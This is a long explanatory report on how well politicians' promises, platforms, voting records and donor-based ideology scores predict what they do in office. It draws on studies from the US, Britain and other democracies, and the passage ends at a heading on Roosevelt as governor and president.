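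Press coverage shows how easily people confuse the two measures. The New World's *Tories failed on half their 2017 manifesto pledges, researchers find* reported that the party had fulfilled only 48 percent of its promises, although the same article gave the raw count as 175 out of 257, or 68 percent. The kept pledges included continued support for the Welsh-language television channel S4C. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that only a third of 39 key commitments from the same manifesto had been implemented or were on track. The rate for one government can therefore range from about 33 to 68 percent, depending on which promises researchers choose and how they weigh them.

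*Campaign Promises to Public Policy* (Ergul, 2024), an undergraduate honors thesis at Emory University, points in a different direction. Ergul chose 38 promises for Trump's first term and 38 for Biden's from PolitiFact's lists, selecting those she thought had mattered most in the campaigns. She counted a promise as fulfilled only if the president did exactly what it said, with no category for partial success. Trump fulfilled 16 (42 percent) and Biden 21 (55 percent), a difference that could easily be chance.

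Those rates are higher than PolitiFact's kept shares, which is surprising given the stricter rule. A literal reading sometimes helps the president. Trump promised a plan to defeat the Islamic State within 30 days, and Ergul counts this as fulfilled because he ordered a plan, regardless of what happened to it. She also counts his promise not to cut Social Security as fulfilled, though it held because Congress rejected cuts that his own budget proposed. A forecaster who relied on that promise would have correctly predicted what happened to Social Security but not what Trump proposed.

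Ergul then tested whether presidents are more likely to keep promises on subjects the public cares about. She measured public concern by the share of people who told the polling company Gallup that a policy area was the country's most important problem. When that share rose from about 3 to about 9 percent, the probability of keeping a promise rose by about 14 percentage points. The effect was no longer statistically significant once she controlled for policy area, so it may only reflect that some areas, such as trade, are easier for a president to act on. Her result also does not contradict Mellon and colleagues, because she measured the importance of subjects, not of individual promises, and a president can keep many small promises about the economy while breaking the large one.

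### Why people think promises are broken

According to The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?*, academics use the term "pledge paradox" for the mismatch between the public's low opinion of promise-keeping and the actual counts of promises kept.

Part of the explanation is that citizens and scholars have different promises in mind. Mueller argues in his doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin that the two groups understand the word "promise" differently, and that voters also depend on the information that reaches them. To study that information, he gathered over 430,000 statements about political commitments from 22 newspapers in Australia, Canada, Ireland and Britain, published between 1979 and 2017, according to University College Dublin. The papers wrote more about broken promises than kept ones, and coverage of both peaked around elections. People also tend to remember broken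 promises better than kept ones.

Voters who judged May's government by Brexit and immigration would have thought it had kept almost none of its promises. They would have been right about those promises, but wrong to assume that the other 250 were kept as rarely. Adam Feldman, one of the researchers on the centrality study, told The New World that voters are not always wrong to doubt a party's most eye-catching pledges.

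### What stops a promise

Qiu's list of eight promises Obama broke illustrates the obstacles fairly well. Three needed laws or money that Congress would not provide: closing Guantanamo, a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. A fourth, uniting Democrats and Republicans behind an agenda, needed Republicans to agree. Two more, greatly reducing the country's oil use and cutting a typical family's health insurance costs by up to $2,500, depended on what millions of other people did. The average family premium instead rose by almost $5,500. Obama's own administration was at fault for the last two, because it badly supervised a programme for homeowners facing foreclosure and weakened its ban on lobbyists with waivers.

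Congress can defeat a promise even when the president's party controls it. Biden failed to get a path to citizenship, a ban on assault weapons, a $15 minimum wage or a national abortion law, although Democrats held both chambers for his first two years. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. His two large party-line laws went through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but he still had to bargain with two Democratic senators. After Republicans took the House, he got little through it.

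The courts often stopped Biden when he tried to act without Congress. The Supreme Court blocked his general cancellation of student debt, and he turned to smaller programs for particular groups. The reasons Sherman and Jacobson give for Trump's stalled promises include the Court's ruling on tariffs, inaction in Congress and a lack of initiative from the White House.

Promises about outcomes that politicians don't control are the riskiest. Trump promised 4 percent annual growth in his first term, but growth never exceeded 2.9 percent. His promise to end a foreign war in a day was never within his power to keep. The political scientist James Curry told Jacobson and Putterman that candidates still make such promises because modest ones don't excite anybody.

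Presidents more often keep the promises they can carry out on their own authority. Nearly 100 days into Trump's first term, Sharockman (2017), in *#PolitiFact100*, could not find one promise he had kept that needed Congress or an outside group. Greenberg (2021), in *Trump's term ends with half of his campaign promises unachieved*, found the same pattern over all four years. Trump left the Paris climate agreement and abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal, but he did not repeal Obamacare or make Mexico pay for a border wall. Biden rejoined the World Health Organization and ended Trump's travel bans by executive order, and Trump's later promise to repeal Biden's order on artificial intelligence was just as easy to keep.

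Even when a promised law is blocked, the promise can still be a good guide to what else the president will do on that issue. When the Senate failed to pass the PRO Act, a bill that unions wanted, Biden appointed pro-union members to the National Labor Relations Board, and they made it easier for some workers to organise.

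## How much of what a government does was in its platform?

Researchers who count kept promises start from the platform. Measuring how much of what a government does was in its platform requires starting from the government's actions and tracing each one back to the campaign. This takes a lot of work, and few have tried it. Most of the evidence comes from a rougher comparison of the themes parties stressed before an election with the themes on which governments later spent money or passed laws.

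### Counting themes

The research on spending relies on the Manifesto Project, a collection of party programmes that political scientists have been coding since 1979. At first, each member of the group handled their own data. Since 1989 the WZB, a social science institute in Berlin, has supported the work, and the project now hires coders and trains them with a handbook and a reliability test (Volkens 2002, *Manifesto Coding Instructions*). The *Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)*, by Volkens, Krause and colleagues (2019), lists 4,456 manifestos by 1,133 parties in 738 elections.

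A coder splits the manifesto into "quasi-sentences", each a sentence or part of one that carries a single policy message. The coder then assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, which, according to Cova (2023), are grouped into seven domains such as the economy, the political system, and welfare and quality of life. Some categories come in pairs. In the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), category 101 is for favourable mentions of countries with which the party's own country has a special relationship (for Britain, its former colonies), and 102 is for hostile ones.

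The result is a list of percentages. If 60 of a manifesto's 1,200 quasi-sentences are about education, the party's emphasis on education is 5 percent. That figure doesn't show what the party promised to do for schools, or how firmly.

How much a party writes about a topic is also an uncertain guide to which way it wants to change policy. Froio, Bevan and Jennings (2016) point out in *Party Mandates and the Politics of Attention* that a party might write a lot about welfare because it wants to cut it. Coders also often disagree about which category a statement belongs in, and *Semi-Automatic Core Sentence Analysis* describes the project's data as having systematically low reliability. Any random errors make the link between platforms and policy look weaker than it is.

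Language models can now do some of this work cheaply. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), a panel of models scored manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election sentence by sentence and ranked the parties on the environment much as a survey of experts had. The models rated the parties as greener than the experts did, which the paper interprets as the gap between what parties promise and what they have done in government. But they only partly recovered how much each party cared about the environment, which is what studies of spending need.

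### The quarrel over federal spending

The best-known attempt to link platforms to budgets is by Budge and Hofferbert (1990), in *Mandates and Policy Outputs*. They took American platforms from 1948 to 1985, matched their themes to areas of federal spending, and asked whether an area got a larger share of the budget when the winning party had written more about it. For each of 12 areas, their preferred model was

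Y = a + b₁R + b₂D + b₃(P × R) + b₄((1 − P) × D)

where Y is the area's percentage of federal spending two years later, which is the first budget a new president can influence. R and D are the percentages of the Republican and Democratic platforms on the matching theme, and P is 1 under a Republican president and 0 under a Democrat. The effect of the Republican platform is therefore b₁ + b₃ when the Republicans win and b₁ alone when they lose.

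Budge and Hofferbert reported very strong relationships between party platforms and government policy, and concluded that American party government "works largely as mandate theories say it should". The claim was startling because most scholars thought American parties were too loose and divided to carry out a programme.

In *Party Platforms, Mandates, and Government Spending*, King and Laver (1993) easily reproduced the original article's results but disputed their interpretation. The original article gave no measure of uncertainty for the effects that mattered, which are sums of coefficients such as b₁ + b₃. King and Laver calculated standard errors for all 24 effects, one for each party in each area. Only 10 were at least two standard errors above zero, so the theory failed most of its tests.

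King and Laver also objected that the model did not account for long trends. Social security's share of the budget rose for decades while defence's share fell, and any two things that drift steadily over the same period will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The 36 yearly budgets also contained much less information than they seemed to, because platforms change only once every four years. When they treated the data as if they were nine presidential terms, the coefficients stayed the same but the standard errors were much larger.

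Behind the original model was an assumption that a new president gets the whole budget he wants in his first attempt. King and Laver replaced it with a partial adjustment model:

Y(this year) = (1 − α) × Y(last year) + α × Y(preferred)

α is the fraction of the gap between current and preferred spending that the president closes each year. Suppose education gets 4 percent of the budget and the new president wants 8. If α is 1, as Budge and Hofferbert assumed, education goes straight to 8 percent. If α is one half, it goes to 6 percent in the first year, then 7, then 7.5. The formula therefore adds last year's spending to the predictors of this year's.

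With that one change, only 4 of the 24 effects remained at least two standard errors above zero, and chance alone would produce about one. One of the four was also hard to believe, because it implied that extra Democratic emphasis on defence raised the defence share under Democratic presidents about 15 times as much as extra Republican emphasis raised it under Republican presidents. The previous year's spending, by contrast, was a clear predictor in at least 11 of the 12 areas.

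King and Laver also noted that most of the estimated effects shrank, commonly by about half. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new coefficients measure only the first year's movement (2 points out of 4 in the education example). They would be about half the size even if platforms mattered as much as Budge and Hofferbert thought. The loss of statistical significance is the more serious problem.

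Budge and Hofferbert, now joined by Michael McDonald, replied in the same issue. They admitted that they had sometimes wrongly used causal language, but argued that a mandate requires only that spending correspond to the winner's emphases, whatever the reason. Winning improved a party's ability to get its themes into the budget in 13 of the 24 cases, and the losers' emphases often predicted lower spending, which would be odd if both were only following a common trend.

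They also thought that controlling for last year's budget was unfair to platforms, because from a president's second year onwards that budget already contains whatever his platform achieved. This objection has some merit. If a president changed spending in his first budget and then held it there, three of his four years would show no change and the model would understate his platform's effect. But the reply conceded the main point, that the correspondence between platforms and budgets exists "almost in its entirety" because the two had similar trends.

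King and Laver made the stronger case. They returned to the debate in *Many publications, but still no evidence* (1999), where they wrote that a non-causal association between platforms and budgets was no more interesting than the one between the winner of the World Series and the party that wins the presidency.

Forecasters may care less about causes, but they have a separate reason to prefer the revised model. They already know this year's budget when they predict next year's, so a platform is useful to them only if it improves the prediction. The revised model comes close to testing this, and for federal spending between 1948 and 1985, platforms added very little that could be distinguished from chance. The data can't show that platforms added nothing, because they cover only nine presidential terms and errors in coding the platforms would hide a modest effect.

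In *Parties, Policies, and Democracy* (1994), Klingemann, Hofferbert, Budge and several colleagues extended the approach to ten democracies and found that party programmes generally corresponded to later spending priorities. The extra countries make it less likely that the American result was a coincidence in one country's budget. But trends could still explain some of the correspondence, since welfare spending grew in most rich democracies after the war, and parties in any of them could have written more about welfare as it grew.

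### What candidates for Congress campaign on

Budgets are hard to predict from platforms because so much of each budget is already settled. Members of Congress have much more choice over the bills they put forward, and their campaigns predict those bills rather well.

Tracy Sulkin, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, compared campaign advertisements with what the winners did afterwards. She used a complete record of the television ads that candidates ran in the country's largest media markets in 1998, 2000 and 2002, which covered 391 House winners and 84 Senate winners, according to the University of Illinois' *News flash*. Her team coded the ads, and the bills that each winner introduced or co-sponsored in the following term, for the same 18 issues, such as taxes, crime, education and defence.

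Members who had talked about an issue were more active on it than members who hadn't. In the strictest statistical model, the difference was significant for 14 of the 18 issues, when chance would produce one at most. Statistical significance does not measure how big the difference was. The article *Campaign Appeals and Legislative Action* reported the House results, and a book by the same author followed in 2011.

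Sulkin also found that candidates who laid out a detailed plan were no more active on the issue later than candidates who only said they cared about it. She explained in the University of Illinois' *Do a candidate's promises match their deeds when elected?* that candidates become specific when the race is close, so a detailed plan is mainly a sign of a tight contest. Attacks on opponents predicted almost nothing about what candidates did later. Candidates who only criticised an opponent on health care, for instance, later did no more about health care than those who never mentioned it.

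Members in safe seats followed through on their campaigns more often than vulnerable members did. Sulkin thinks this is partly because keeping promises wins votes and so makes a seat safer. The exception is a small group who face no real opponent and follow through rather little.

Senators were less consistent than representatives, which she put down to their broader campaigns. A typical House candidate talks about four or five issues, according to the University of Illinois' *Promises, Promises* (2008), while a senator talks about more and so has more to follow up on.

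Sachleben looked for signs of sincerity on congressional candidates' websites and found that candidates who tied an issue to their own life story were more likely to act on it once elected. *Outcome Consequential Campaigning*, a 2024 working paper on more than 800 representatives, found that those who had campaigned as bipartisan became more effective lawmakers. The paper contrasts Scott Peters, a Democrat who moved bills through key stages in every Congress even when his party was in the minority, with Tony Cárdenas, a more partisan Democrat who got none through the House until the party took control in 2019.

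Sponsoring a bill takes little effort, and only about 10 percent of introduced bills pass, which limits what a forecaster can conclude from Sulkin's finding. She studied sponsorship instead of votes because it shows a member's own initiative rather than the outcome. Her results are good evidence about who will push for a law on a given subject, but much weaker evidence about whether Congress will pass one.

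In earlier work summarised by Good Authority, Sulkin found that members of Congress regularly take up the priority issues of the challengers they beat, and act on them.

### From the manifesto to the statute book

Britain should be where platforms matter most for legislation, because its governments can usually enact what they propose. Froio and colleagues tested whether topics that got more space in the Conservative and Labour manifestos also got more Acts of Parliament between 1983 and 2008. They sorted each statement in the manifestos, and each Act, into the topics of the UK Policy Agendas Project, which include health, housing and defence.

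Over a whole parliament, the governing party's manifesto slightly predicted how many Acts were passed on each topic. When Froio and colleagues controlled for the number of Acts on the same topic in the previous parliament, each extra mention of a topic in the manifesto was associated with 0.037 more Acts on it. That is one more Act for every 27 mentions, or about 2 percent of an average manifesto of 1,235 quasi-sentences. The losing party's manifesto had no detectable effect.

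The number of Acts on the topic in the previous parliament mattered much more. Its coefficient was 0.66, so a topic with ten more Acts than usual in one parliament would be expected to have six or seven more than usual in the next. Froio and colleagues interpret this more loosely, as two-thirds of the issues carrying over from one parliament to the next. Britain changed its governing party only once in those years, in 1997, so part of the carry-over must be the same party continuing its own work.

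They then ran a year-by-year version with three more competing influences on the government's attention. The first was the Queen's Speech, in which the government sets out its plans at the start of each session of parliament. The second was public concern, measured by the share of people who named an issue as the most important facing the country. The third was news coverage, measured by the front-page headlines of The Times every Wednesday.

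| Possible influence on the number of Acts in a year | Result in Froio and colleagues' full model |
|---|---|
| Acts on the same topic the year before | Strong: about half of any surplus persisted (0.496) |
| Queen's Speech, after removing what the other factors explain | Clear: 0.187 more Acts per mention |
| Public concern the year before | Small but significant |
| Front-page news the year before | No detectable effect |
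| Governing party's manifesto | No detectable effect once the opposition's is included |
| Opposition's manifesto | No detectable effect once the governing party's is included |

Each manifesto had a small effect when it was the only one in the model. The effects faded when both were included because the two manifestos had such similar emphases (a correlation of 0.71) that the model could not separate their effects. When Froio and colleagues combined the two into a single measure, its effect was significant again.

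Adding both manifestos to the model raised the share of variation in the number of Acts that it explained from 40.7 to 42.0 percent. This slightly understates their contribution, because the model also includes the previous year's Acts, which reflect some of the manifesto's influence from earlier in the same parliament. Even so, a forecaster who knew what parliament had been legislating about, what was in the government's latest Queen's Speech and what the public was worried about would have gained very little by adding the manifestos.

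The comparison is also unfair to the manifesto, because ministers write a new speech for every session and can take account of events since the election. But forecasters can use the speeches too, and in Britain the first one usually comes only a few weeks after an election.

### Other countries, and the opposition's themes

British governments follow the themes of their platforms unusually poorly, although they have the best record on pledges. Isabelle Guinaudeau and Emiliano Grossman compared winning platforms with later policy in Germany, Denmark, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. According to the CNRS's *Election campaigns and platforms do have an impact on public policy*, the themes of the winning platform matched those of the laws passed during the term in the first four countries, and the match had not weakened since the 1980s. In Britain, campaign themes correlated with parliamentary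 debates only for the first six months of a term.

This is surprising because British governments keep so many of their pledges. The most likely explanation is the one Cowley gave for Rose's similar finding, that manifestos cover only a small part of what governments do. Governments elsewhere may drop more of their pledges and still spend their time on the subjects they campaigned on.

The match in the other countries does not mean that voters chose the agenda by choosing a party. *Do elections still matter?* (Grossman and Guinaudeau, 2022) found that campaign priorities shaped the later agenda, but that the agenda came from the party system as a whole rather than from the winners alone. When one party's theme attracts coverage, its rivals take a position on it too, so immigration or the environment enters the platforms of parties that would not normally campaign on it. Grossman and Guinaudeau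 call this a "tunnel of attention", and an issue inside it is more likely to lead to reform whoever wins.

If both main parties devote a lot of space in their platforms to housing, a forecaster can say before the election that legislation on housing is likely whichever wins. The winner's platform is then useful mainly for guessing the direction of that legislation. Theme counts don't help with this, because an Act to sell off public housing and an Act to build more of it both count as one Act on housing.

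### Business that nobody campaigned on

No one has worked out what percentage of a modern government's actions its platform announced. The theme studies can't be used to calculate it, because they count any law on a subject the party stressed, even if the law itself was a complete surprise. If anything, this should make platforms appear to cover more of what governments do than they really cover. Yet the manifestos added only about one percentage point to the explained variation in British Acts, which suggests that most legislation has other origins.

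Inherited business is probably the largest of these. The best available measures are Froio and colleagues' carry-over figures, which are roughly two-thirds from one parliament to the next and half from one year to the next. These are upper limits, because two successive parliaments can each pass many Acts on a topic such as crime without the later Acts continuing the earlier ones.

Deadlines explain some of the carry-over. Income tax in Britain legally expires each year unless parliament renews it in a Finance Act. Parliament also has to renew the legal basis of the armed forces every five years. The US Congress has to pass spending bills each year or parts of the government shut down. A forecaster can predict that these laws will come up without reading any platform, though the platform may help predict what goes into them.

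Events account for another part of what governments do, and here the statistics are weakest. News coverage had no detectable effect on the number of British Acts, but one front page a week is a crude measure of events, and the count treats an emergency law the same as a minor technical one. An economic crisis or a terrorist attack can dominate a government's agenda for a year while adding only a few Acts. Platforms don't include such laws because the parties didn't know they would be needed.

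## Do politicians keep their positions when they change office?

When a platform doesn't cover a subject, a forecaster can still look at the politician's record. The record is useful only if politicians keep acting as they did before. The best evidence on that comes from the US Congress, whose members cast hundreds of recorded votes in each two-year term. Governors and presidents don't cast these votes, so scholars have had to find other ways to compare them with legislators.

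### Turning votes into a map

The standard way to estimate a politician's position from recorded votes, or roll calls, is NOMINATE, a statistical method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began developing in the 1980s. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, explain it with the table of driving distances in a road atlas. Someone with a ruler and a compass could draw a map from the table, because the distances between the cities largely fix where each city must go.

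The distance between two senators is the share of roll calls on which they disagree, among those where both voted. If they both vote on 500 roll calls and take opposite sides on 200, the distance is 0.40. McCarty and colleagues also include the president, counting his announced position on a bill as a vote. In 1967 and 1968, Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, was 0.28 from the California Republican Thomas Kuchel and 0.55 from the Arkansas Democrat William Fulbright.

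NOMINATE works directly from the votes, without the table of distances. It gives each member a point on the map and draws a "cutting line" for each roll call, with the predicted yes votes on one side and the predicted no votes on the other. The predictions are least certain for members close to the line. When the Senate passed the Open Housing Act of 1968 by 71 votes to 20, the line put three senators on the wrong side. Guessing that every senator would vote yes would have produced 20 errors, so the line removed 17 of them, or 85 percent. The line for the House vote removed 72 percent.

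One or two dimensions are usually enough to map the positions of members of Congress, and today a single dimension from liberal to conservative is nearly enough. In the Congress elected in 2006, that dimension alone accounted for about 93 percent of members' votes.

### How steady are members of Congress?

McCarty and colleagues conclude that members do not change ideologically after they reach Congress. Edward Kennedy's position barely moved in 45 years in the Senate, and Robert Byrd's moved only a short distance in nearly 50.

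However, the method partly builds in this stability. The version used for those two examples lets a member move only in a straight line over a career, so it could not show a politician who moved left and then back. The main scores on Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE results, assume that members never move, although the site also offers scores estimated separately for each Congress, according to Voteview's *Data* (2021).

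A model that assumes members of Congress keep the same position throughout their careers classifies their votes almost as accurately as models that let them move. In *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015) treated the House and Senate as one legislature and gave each member a single position for a whole career, linking the chambers through the 650 people who had served in both. According to Voteview, this model correctly classified 87.2 percent of about 17 million votes. Separate models that let members drift within each chamber correctly classified 87.8 percent of House votes and 86.1 percent of Senate votes, or 87.5 percent combined, an improvement of about one vote in 400.

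This is good evidence that most members stay on the same side of most votes, but weaker evidence that their positions never change. Party alone predicts most votes, so a member could shift within the party's range without changing sides on many of them. The model also assumes that the 650 members who connect the chambers did not change. If they had all become more moderate on entering the Senate, the shift would have appeared as a difference between the chambers. Asmussen and Jo (2017), in *Anchors Away*, criticise existing methods for restricting how members' estimated positions can change over time.

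Small shifts can also add up when many members move in the same direction. Moskowitz reports that roughly half of the recent rise in polarization on the standard scores comes from sitting members growing more extreme, and the other half from newcomers who are more extreme than the people they replaced. Critics think the scores mix changes in members' views with changes in party loyalty, so some of the apparent movement may be members voting more loyally with their party. Either way, a long-serving politician will probably vote a little further from the centre than their early record suggests.

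Early votes in Congress are a poorer guide to a politician's positions than later votes. In *Congressional Voting over Legislative Careers*, Stratmann (2000) found that members' votes vary more in their early years and follow the party line more closely, so a junior member's record may reflect the party's positions more than the member's own.

A voting score averages hundreds of votes, so a reversal on one bill hardly affects it. LSE's *Legislators flip flop on passing a bill when they think voters want them to* (2017) describes legislators who contradicted their own recorded positions when economic conditions in their districts changed. They did this more often on the final passage of a bill, which voters notice, than on procedural votes. Party was still the best predictor of how they voted. Lipman (2023) found that members of the minority party and members with moderate constituencies were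 more likely than others to take different positions on the two kinds of vote.

### When the voters change

Politicians who move from the House to the Senate keep their party and their professed beliefs but face a new electorate. In *Legislative Responsiveness to Constituency Change* (2016), the political scientist Kristina Miler studied the 106 people who served in both chambers between 1960 and 2008. She measured their voting with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal campaign group that scores members from 0 to 100 on selected prominent votes. She measured the change in their electorate by comparing how the old district and the new state had voted in the most recent presidential election.

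House members who became senators tended to shift their votes in the direction of their new electorate, whether it was more liberal or more conservative, and bigger changes in the electorate came with bigger changes in their votes. Miler (2016), in *When House members become senators their politics adapt to be more acceptable*, found shifts ranging from 28 points more liberal to 20 points more conservative. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, moved to an electorate 10 points less Democratic than his House district, and his liberal voting score fell by more than 9 points. Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, moved to one that was 10 points more Democratic, and his score rose by 17.

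Miler found the same pattern when she compared two, four or six years on either side of the move, and when she used NOMINATE scores instead of ADA ratings. But her sample includes only people who won a Senate seat. Politicians who could not adapt to a statewide electorate may have lost or never run, so the average House member might adapt less.

Redistricting provides a similar test without a change of job. Every ten years, after the census, states redraw House districts, which gives some representatives different voters. Jones and Walsh (2017), in *How Do Voters Matter?*, used the changes of the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s and found that a larger Democratic share in a district moved its representative's votes in Congress to the left. This was partly because a Democrat was more likely to win the seat, but individual representatives of both parties also moved towards their new voters, whether or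 not partisans drew the boundaries.

### Person, party and the fear of losing

These shifts look smaller next to the difference between the parties. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) measured that difference in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* by comparing House districts that a Democrat barely won with those that a Republican barely won.

Chance largely determines the winner of a race decided by a point or two, so districts that narrowly elected a Democrat should otherwise be similar to those that narrowly elected a Republican. Lee and colleagues found that the ADA scores of the two groups had differed by only 3.5 points in the years before the close election, well within the margin of error. They then looked at 915 races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat received between 48 and 52 percent of the vote, and found that the winning Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than the winning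 Republicans in the following term.

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the fear of losing the next election makes politicians moderate their votes. A party that already holds a seat has an advantage at the next election. If fear of losing matters, a Democrat who wins by unseating a Republican should vote less liberally than a Democrat who was defending the seat. They tested this in three steps:

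1. Two years after the close race, the districts held another election. In the term that followed, representatives of the districts that Democrats had barely won scored 21.2 points higher than representatives of the districts that Republicans had barely won.
2. Much of that gap must exist simply because the first group elected more Democrats. Barely winning the seat raised the chance of a Democratic victory next time by 48 percentage points. Multiplying 0.48 by the 47.6-point difference between the parties gives 22.8 points.
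3. Anything left over would be the effect of politicians adjusting to their chances. But 21.2 minus 22.8 is slightly below zero, and statistically no different from it.

So the whole effect came from which party won, not from politicians moderating when they felt weak. Results were similar with NOMINATE scores and other interest groups' ratings. Button's *A Replication of 'Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?'* found the same results using newer statistical methods, according to FORRT's *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Matsusaka (2025) also concludes that legislators' own ideology affects their individual votes much more than worry about re-election does.

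Jones and Walsh's redistricting result may be compatible with the earlier work they present it as contradicting, because the studies changed different things. Lee and colleagues varied how secure a party was in the same district, while redistricting changed the voters, as did the move to the Senate in Miler's study. A politician might ignore a narrow margin and still notice that the new electorate wants something else. Lee and colleagues also caution that their results are little evidence of whether members generally represent their constituents.

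In a rough comparison using ADA scores, Wyden's shift was about a fifth of the difference between the parties, Mathias's was a little over a third, and the largest in Miler's data was just under three-fifths. A forecaster should therefore expect politicians with new voters to move towards those voters, but usually to remain much closer to their own party than to the other.

Politicians who switch parties would be the cleanest test of whether positions come from the person or the party, because their voters often stay the same. Shor (2025) notes that there have been only about three dozen cases in Congress since the Second World War. Poole did not expect switchers to keep the same positions. In a separate analysis that estimated members' positions from all the votes in Congress, he treated the best-known switchers, such as Strom Thurmond, as two different people, according to Voteview's *Optimal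 Classification Scores* (2015).

### Turning donations into a position

Voting records can't be used to estimate the positions of politicians who have never been legislators. Only about a quarter of the governors who served between 1991 and 2013 had NOMINATE scores or an equivalent from earlier service in Congress or a state legislature. Adam Bonica, a political scientist, solved much of this problem by estimating politicians' positions from who gives money to whom.

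Bonica (2014), in *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace*, used more than 100 million contributions to estimate candidates' ideology from who donates to them. For example, a candidate for governor who shares many donors with Elizabeth Warren and hardly any with Ted Cruz is probably on the left. The resulting CFscores (campaign finance scores) run from about −2 for the most liberal to +2 for the most conservative. People who give in both state and federal races make it possible to place governors and members of Congress on the same scale, much as the 650 members who served in both chambers do for the House and Senate. The database covers local, state and federal elections from 1979 to 2012 (Bonica 2013).

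Campaign contributions can be used to estimate the ideology of newcomers to politics, provided they have raised money. In *Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions Using Supervised Machine Learning*, Bonica (2016) found that the contributions candidates received before taking office were highly informative about how they would later vote.

Some donors give to gain influence, not because they agree with the candidate. Other scholars surveyed donors and found that, within each party, donors' CFscores were only weakly related to their policy views. Later analyses of the same data by Bonica and by Seth Warner found stronger links.

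### Do donors' choices predict what governors do?

Warner's *Measuring Executive Ideology and Its Influence* (2022) tested CFscores on governors. Of the 223 people who governed a state between 1991 and 2013, 152 had scores, which ranged from −1.45 for Howard Dean of Vermont to +1.35 for Jack Dalrymple of North Dakota. Bonica calculates a governor's score from donations made before the first term and does not update it, so any link between the score and behaviour in office is a real prediction.

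Across all governors, the scores correlated at about 0.9 with the votes some had cast as legislators and with the positions voters assigned them in surveys. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between Democrats and Republicans, which a forecaster can see without a database, so Warner looked at the correlation within each party.

He tested two kinds of behaviour in office: the balance of liberal and conservative proposals in governors' annual speeches to their legislatures, and whether governors signed a law or order protecting gay employees from discrimination in states that had no such protection when they took office.

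| Warner's test | Democratic governors | Republican governors |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with other measures of ideology | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Proposals in annual speeches, per point to the right | 0.78 standard deviations more conservative | More conservative, but not statistically significant |
| Chance of signing protections for gay employees, per point to the right | About 73 percentage points lower | About 42 percentage points lower |
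| Effect on state policy, compared with the legislature's ideology | About twice as large | Roughly equal |

Warner describes governors as "73%" and "42%" less likely to sign, but his models are linear regressions on a yes-or-no outcome, so the figures must be percentage points. They are also for a one-point difference on the scale, which is large within a party. The most common Democratic scores lie between −0.75 and −1, so moving a typical Democrat one point to the right would put them at about the centre of American politics. A half-point difference would imply effects of about 37 percentage points for Democrats and 21 for Republicans.

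Even these smaller effects may overstate the governor's own influence, because liberal states tend to have both liberal governors and legislatures that send them such bills to sign. This matters little for predicting what a governor will do in the same state, but a lot for predicting what they would do as president.

The last row of the table comes from Warner's most ambitious test. He tested how well the ideology of the governor, the legislature and the public predicted how liberal each state's policies were, using an index of 148 policies in even-numbered years from 1991 to 2011. He ran separate models for economic and social policy, and for Democratic and Republican governors, so that he compared each governor only with others of the same party. In all four models, the governor's ideology had two to eight times the effect of the public's, but it had a larger effect than the legislature's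 only under Democratic governors.

These results depend heavily on how the models compare states. Before estimating the effects, Warner subtracted a fraction λ of each state's average from its figures for each year. A λ of 0 would mean comparing all states with one another, while a λ of 1 would mean using only changes within each state, testing whether policy shifts when a more liberal governor succeeds a more conservative one of the same party. The median λ was 0.85, which Warner considers close enough to 1 to account for most of the differences between states.

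But when Warner set λ to 1, most of the effects were no longer statistically significant. States differ from one another far more than any state changes in two years, so even a small weight on comparisons between states could produce much of the result. The null results are also inconclusive, because 152 imprecise scores spread over 50 states leave few useful comparisons within each state. The models also leave out interest groups and other influences on policy. Warner calls the analysis preliminary. It shows that states with more liberal governors have more liberal policies than other states with governors of the same party, but not that replacing the governor would change a state's policies.

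### What a record adds once the party is known

A candidate's CFscore adds little to party as a predictor of votes in Congress. Warner cites a study by Chris Tausanovitch and Christopher Warshaw in which CFscores improved predictions of members' votes by only 1 percent over predictions based on party alone. Most votes already divide the parties, so a better measure has little left to explain.

A politician's individual record is more useful on questions that split their party, as protection for gay employees did. Many Democratic governors declined to act on it, and a few Republicans did act. The parties used to overlap more. In Warner's data, 13 Democratic governors had more conservative scores than the most liberal Republican. But after the 2010 elections, fewer than one in four Democratic governors and one in six Republicans were moderates, which Warner defines as having a score between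 −0.5 and 0.5. As the governors in each party become more alike, a forecaster gains less from knowing which of them won.

Governors' annual speeches matched donations, earlier votes and voters' opinions only moderately. Warner takes this as a sign that the speeches contain information about governors' preferences that the other measures miss. A speech may also reflect a weak economy or a hostile legislature, so it is a better guide to what a governor will attempt in the coming year than to the governor's underlying views.

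Scores are least useful on new issues. NOMINATE draws the cutting line for a roll call after members have voted, so the 93 percent figure measures how well the lines fit past votes. Someone forecasting a vote on a new bill knows roughly where each member stands but has to guess where the line will fall.

The new issue may also divide people differently from the old ones. In the mid-twentieth century, a southern Democrat could support most of his party's economic programme and still oppose letting Black Americans vote, while some Republicans who opposed that programme championed civil rights. McCarty and colleagues needed a second dimension to account for votes between about 1937 and 1970, and it was largely independent of the first. A senator's votes on the minimum wage were therefore little help in predicting his vote on civil rights, and his region was a better predictor.

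## What carried over when governors became president?

Ideology scores can place a governor between left and right, but they can't show whether he will pursue a particular state programme as president. That requires comparing his record in both offices, one policy at a time. Since 1932 Americans have elected five former governors as president: Franklin Roosevelt of New York, Jimmy Carter of Georgia, Ronald Reagan of California, Bill Clinton of Arkansas and George W. Bush of Texas. They generally pursued the causes they had fought for in their states, but some laws they had signed reluctantly as governors were very poor guides to what they did as president.

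### Roosevelt's relief agency

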